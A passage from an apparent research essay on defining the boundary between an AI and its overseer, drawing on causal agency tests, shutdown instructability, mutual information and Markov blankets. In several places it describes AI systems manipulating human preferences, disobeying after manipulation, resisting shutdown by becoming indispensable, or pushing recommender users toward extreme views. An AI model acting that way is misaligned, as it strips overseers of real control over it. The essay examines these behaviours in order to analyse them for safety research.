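That arrow depends on their assumption that the AI chooses the best possible rule, which the delivery robot may not do. The robot can earn 10 by the short route or 8 by the long one, and a supervisor stops it on half of its short trips. If the supervisor starts stopping only one short trip in ten and the robot learns again from scratch, the average value of the short route rises from 5 to 9, so a robot that maximizes its reward will switch to it. A robot that uses Q-learning and records each stop as a replaced action values the short route at 10 both before and after the change. Its rule responds to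 the rewards, so it counts as an agent, but no arrow runs from the supervisor's rule to the robot's.

One can run the same experiment on the supervisor by changing how the robot behaves. If the robot becomes much safer, a supervisor who stops it to prevent accidents will intervene less often, while one who tosses a coin will still stop half the trips. The graph drawn by Kenton and colleagues shows only the AI as a decision maker, because it treats the override as a chance event.

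| | Overseer adapts to the AI | Overseer doesn't adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **AI adapts to the overseer** | Two partners learn to work together, or two opponents try to outwit each other | A robot learns to avoid a supervisor who tosses a coin |
| **AI doesn't adapt** | A supervisor learns when to stop a robot that ignores stops | A timer switches off a machine with a fixed program |

The goals of two agents can show whether they are partners or opponents, even though mutual adaptation can't. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to an assistance game, it assigned all of the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake. Their proof assumes that separate agents have separate goals, and they hope that a later version will be able to tell apart two agents who share one. But the result is useful for deciding where the overseer belongs, because the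 procedure places the overseer inside the system on the basis of the shared goal. If the robot had a payoff of its own, the same experiments would show two agents.

Another of their examples shows that an analyst can't draw the boundary just anywhere. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. An analyst can accurately describe them as two agents or, in less detail, as a single agent that seeks reward. But an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed mechanism will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. By the same reasoning, an analyst can model an adaptive overseer and an AI as two agents, or sometimes as one, but will go wrong by treating the overseer as fixed.

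### The overseer as something to steer

An AI has an incentive to influence its overseer if changing what the overseer wants or does would help the AI achieve its goal. On a causal graph, the overseer then lies on a path from the AI's decision to the AI's utility. Moving the overseer inside the system does not remove that path.

Suppose an AI's goal is to close the gap between the temperature of a room and the temperature the human prefers. On a hot day the room is at 24 degrees and she prefers 20. The AI needs 3 units of effort to cool the room by one degree, and 1 unit to persuade her to like it one degree warmer. Cooling the room would take 12 units and persuading her takes 4, so the AI persuades her. The human and the AI have reached their joint target exactly, but they did so because her preference changed to match the room.

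One can check whether the persuasion was a means to the AI's goal by making the human more stubborn. If persuasion takes 5 units per degree, the AI will cool the room instead. Its behavior depends on how she responds to influence, which Kenton and colleagues take as the sign of goal-directed influence. The original AI in the heated room fails this check. It also changed the preference of a human, who got used to the warmth, but it would have heated the room the same way if she hadn't.

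The path through the overseer can be hard to see. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might push its users towards extreme views because their clicks would then be easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with other researchers that designers reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions instead of for actual clicks. This seems to remove the incentive, because the user's changed opinions no longer affect the reward on the causal graph. But if the designers built the model from records of earlier users' clicks, those records will reflect how people's opinions shift in response to recommendations. Those shifts then affect the model's predictions and the system's choices, so the influence is still goal-directed. Since the same graph fits both a safe system and an unsafe one, distinguishing them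 requires examining the mechanisms.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt formalize the absence of harmful influence as a requirement called "shutdown instructability", which has three conditions. First, the AI must be obedient, shutting down whenever the human asks, including in situations where she would not normally ask. Second, it must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue would be worse for her than stopping it. Third, the AI must be cautious, so that shutting it down would not on average leave her below a neutral level of welfare. Without this last condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

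Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, an AI that meets these conditions benefits the human or at least does no harm. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the AI to stop, and the obedient AI does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping is acceptable on average.

Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that some people are better off without. In a simple version, half the users gain 1 from talking to it, half lose 1, and a shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone and stops when asked is worth 0.5 on average, because the users it would harm switch it off. They also describe a chatbot that manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. It works out what suits each user, so it still shuts down whenever it should. But if a user came to want nothing except to be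 obeyed, this chatbot would be worth −1, which is worse than a shutdown.

Results alone therefore don't show who is in control, so Carey and Everitt add a test of what would happen if the human changed her mind. They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would still do at least as well as a shutdown however her values and behavior changed, as long as she stayed vigilant. This test resembles measuring sensitivity to the overseer, but it requires a minimum level of benefit instead of measuring how far the outcome moves.

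Under this guarantee, the AI can still manipulate the human's mood, or her instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it does enough good to outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Another weakness is that vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the human, which is what designers find hardest to specify.

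A designer can instead target the incentive with a method called "causal indifference". The AI plans for a world where the shutdown order comes and for one where it doesn't, and ignores any effect its actions have on which occurs. It gains nothing by influencing whether the order comes but still has reason to prepare for it, as the owners of the robot that shuts down at 2 a.m. would want. However, it has no reason to keep the human properly informed.

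Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and the human. If a tired overseer replaces an attentive one and doesn't notice when to intervene, the property may no longer hold, even though the AI's program hasn't changed. Inspecting the AI alone therefore can't establish that the property holds.

### One bit from the overseer

Information theory offers a way to measure how much of the overseer's preference reaches the outcome. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

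H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible values and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a preference P and an outcome X is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(P; X) = H(X) − H(X | P)

Suppose the human in the heated room is equally likely to prefer 20 or 24 degrees, and her preference doesn't change. Her preference then has one bit of entropy. The results below assume that there is no noise and that both parties otherwise behave as before.

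| AI | Resting temperature if she prefers 20 or 24 | AI's push at rest, in degrees a step | Information in the temperature | Information in the AI's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.17 or 24.83 | +0.42 or +0.08 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Totals its errors | 25 either way | +0.50 or +0.10 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Adopts her setting | 20 or 24 | 0 either way | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With the original AI, the temperature carries the whole bit about her preference, so an observer with a perfect thermometer could tell what she wanted. But changing her preference by 4 degrees moves the room by only 0.67 degrees, which she would hardly feel. With the AI that totals its errors, the bit goes into the AI's heating, which exactly cancels her push. The heating then reflects her preference perfectly, but she has no control over the temperature.

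A less accurate thermometer makes the measure more useful. Suppose its readings are off by up to a degree in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The readings for the original AI's two resting temperatures then overlap, so only a third of them reveal the preference, and the information falls to a third of a bit. The AI that adopts her setting still provides the full bit, because its two temperatures are 4 degrees apart. Noise therefore makes the information depend on the size of the effect, but also on the amount of noise.

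Records of a controller at work can be even more misleading. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a simulated controller that responds to its accumulated error, as the AI with the running total does. The controller's task was to hold a variable at zero against a disturbance that varied smoothly for 1,000 seconds. The disturbance had a correlation of −0.999 with the controller's output but only 0.043 with the controlled variable, a value Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero. Yet the disturbance acts directly on that variable and affects the controller only through it. Someone who audited the heated room by looking for correlations could conclude that the AI closely monitors the human, because its heating follows her preference so well.

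Records can also make it look as if the human influences an outcome when she doesn't. Suppose she wants a cooler room on hot days, and an AI that has never received an instruction cools the room whenever hot weather is forecast. The temperature will match her preference even though she has no effect on it. An investigator can check for this by changing her setting at random and seeing whether the temperature changes.

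Even a real influence may have the opposite of its intended effect. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, compared two controllers on the task of matching a random binary signal. The signal passed through a sensor, a memory and an actuator, which flipped it 10%, 5% and 10% of the time. One controller was designed to match the signal and the other to reverse it. The first succeeded 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%, although each link carried as much information in one controller as in the other. Likewise, an AI that always does the opposite of what its overseer wants would score as well on a measure of information flow as one that obeys.

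LuValle and colleagues also prove that a controller that succeeds more than half the time must pass a minimum amount of information across each link, provided the signal is unpredictable and can reach the response only through these links. At a success rate of 78.8%, the minimum is about a quarter of a bit. A break in the chain between the overseer and the outcome therefore rules out this kind of control, but an intact chain doesn't prove that she has it.

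### Where new information enters

Information can also help locate the boundary itself. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They want a method that doesn't rely on membranes or other physical edges, and that visitors to another planet could use to find living things without knowing what to look for. They distinguish organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which differ in how much they depend on their environment and how much information they inherit. On this account, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others.

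An important idea in this approach is informational closure. Let S be the present state of a system, S_next its state one step later, and E the present state of its surroundings. The system is informationally closed if

I(S_next; E | S) = 0

which means that once somebody knows the state of the system, learning about its surroundings doesn't improve their prediction of what the system will do next. If the quantity is above zero, it measures the new information flowing in from outside. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) describes a closed system, loosely, as one that people can describe without mentioning its environment.

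A system can be closed even though its surroundings still affect it. Suppose the system consists of the original AI and the room, which starts at 20 degrees, and the human is outside with a fixed preference for 20 or 24. After one step the temperature is 22.5 or 22.9, so one bit has entered the system. From then on, an analyst who knows the equation and the number of steps can work out her preference from the temperature, so her later actions add no information. The system is now closed, although once the temperature settles, she still pushes it down at every step.

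That is why the analyst could replace the human and the AI with a single controller aiming for 24.17. A human who applies one fixed, known rule can be written into the equations. Similarly, a line of code could replace a clerk who approves every payment below a set limit and rejects the rest, as long as the limit didn't change.

Now suppose the human forms a new preference at every step, choosing 20 or 24 with equal chance. Each choice changes the next temperature by 0.4 degrees, and the earlier temperatures don't help predict the choice. Each step therefore brings in one bit of new information, so the AI and the room never become closed. No fixed term in the equation can replace her, because nobody knows in advance what she will decide. This is closer to what people usually want from an overseer, which is to judge cases the designers didn't foresee.

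New judgment doesn't guarantee control either. If the AI keeps a running total, the human's choices still move the temperature from one step to the next, but the long-run average stays at 25, even if she supplies a new bit at every step for years.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose a way to find the boundary by starting with a small system and adding parts to it. They track the inflow of new information, and also the system's autonomy, which in its simplest form is the mutual information between its present state and its next one. When a part joins the system,

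new inflow = old inflow − what the part was supplying to the system + what the surroundings supply to the part

A part has a good claim to be inside if adding it raises autonomy and reduces the inflow.

This rule gives different answers for two overseers who look the same to the machine. If the human makes up her own mind at each step, adding her reduces the inflow from one bit to zero, so she belongs inside. If she takes each preference from a weather forecast, adding her leaves the inflow at one bit, because the forecast's bit replaces hers, and the rule gives no reason to include her. An overseer therefore belongs inside if she is a source of new information rather than a relay, but she may look like a source only because the analyst hasn't recorded the forecast.

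The rule needs both conditions. The 100 lamps that a timer always switches off add nothing to autonomy, because their next state is never in doubt. But suppose the room also has 100 light switches that nobody touches, each equally likely to be up or down. Each switch's current position perfectly predicts its next one, so each adds one bit of autonomy, although it has nothing to do with the temperature. Autonomy alone would put all 100 switches inside the boundary. The inflow condition keeps them out because they supply nothing to the rest of the system.

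A related idea, the Markov blanket, also lists the channels between the two sides. It is a set of variables that separates one part of a statistical model from the rest. Once you know the values of these variables, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things, whose senses and actions stand between their inner states and the outside world. If a human can influence an AI only through a dial, the dial is part of the blanket between them. If she can also open a window, the blanket must include the thermometer that the AI reads, because her preference can now affect the AI through the temperature too.

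Critics, including the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg, object that a blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further assumptions. One reason for doubt is that blankets are so common. If the dial is the only channel, the dial, the wire behind it and the memory cell that stores its setting each separate the human from the AI's heating, and nothing in the mathematics identifies any one of them as the edge of the AI. A blanket can also separate things in time. In the room with a fixed and known preference, the present temperature separates past temperatures from future ones, but it isn't the surface of an object.

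### What the tests take from the frame

Abel and colleagues would point out that someone must make choices before using any of these tests. These choices are narrower than deciding where the overseer belongs, but they can still change the result.

| Test | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to changed consequences | The variables, and whether the system includes its training or design |
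| Shutdown instructability | What is good for the human, and what counts as shutting down |
| Information in the outcome | The preferences to try, and how precisely to measure the result |
| Informational closure and autonomy | The variables and the length of a time step |
| Markov blanket | The variables and the statistical model that connects them |

The most common issue is the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues illustrate it with a thermometer. If the graph includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out accuracy instead makes it the goal. None of these descriptions is unreasonable, but an omission matters more when people want to know who is responsible. If an analyst leaves out the overseer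 who chose an AI's goal, the procedure can attribute her decision to the AI.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the right variables and time scale beforehand, but hope that the search for individuals will reveal both. That search is large because there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and its surroundings, or 1,048,574 ways for 20 variables, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to model ecosystems and warns against confusing the informational boundary of a group of species with the edge of its natural environment, which includes physical conditions that the model leaves out.

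Much recent work starts from a boundary chosen in advance. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the experimental setup, and suggest that future work check whether a result holds across several plausible boundaries. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also starts with a given interface, but builds separate predictive models of the environment, the agent, and the two together. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each agent has its own division between the variables it models and those it treats as external.

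*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tries to find part of the boundary by experiment. The method temporarily overrides a learning agent's actions and records which of the agent's observations change as a result. An overseer whose behavior changed would fall within the agent's sphere of influence. The method assumes that the chosen measurements can detect a change from every real influence, which is not always true of Kennaway's controllers. Suppose the preference of the human in the room with the error-totaling AI suddenly changes from 24 degrees to 20. The temperature falls by about half a degree over the next few steps, but after twenty steps it is back within 0.02 degrees of 25. Her influence on the temperature would be detectable early on, but a test that measured only the later temperatures would probably miss it.

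Of the proposals, *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) comes closest to removing the analyst's choice. It concerns cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule. Doubrovinski starts from the problem that no measure of information content can distinguish two identical patterns, even though changing one need not affect the other. A later region of the grid counts as a descendant of an earlier one only if people can infer from it what change someone made to the earlier region, and can locate it with a short program. The short-program requirement stops an analyst from assembling a descendant out of whichever scattered cells happen to hold the information.

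Doubrovinski proves that neither ingredient is enough alone, because two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. The AI that copied its overseer's setting a single time poses the same problem.

The definitions also don't require specifying an individual's shape, or even distances on the grid. Translating the system into an equivalent one, with matching cells and matching possible changes, leaves the individuals the same. This partly supplies the conversion rule that agency has lacked. Individuality comes in degrees here, because the analyst can vary how many bits of mismatch to tolerate and see over what range two patterns remain separate. Under one simple rule, a square pattern with sides q cells long splits into four individuals by step q, and the split persists over a range of tolerances that grows roughly with q².

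But the cells, and the changes that people can make to them, are still given at the start. In a cellular automaton, the rules of the grid supply both. For an overseer and an AI, somebody would have to choose the basic units, which could be people and programs, messages, or neurons and memory cells. Nobody has yet shown that these choices would lead to the same individuals.
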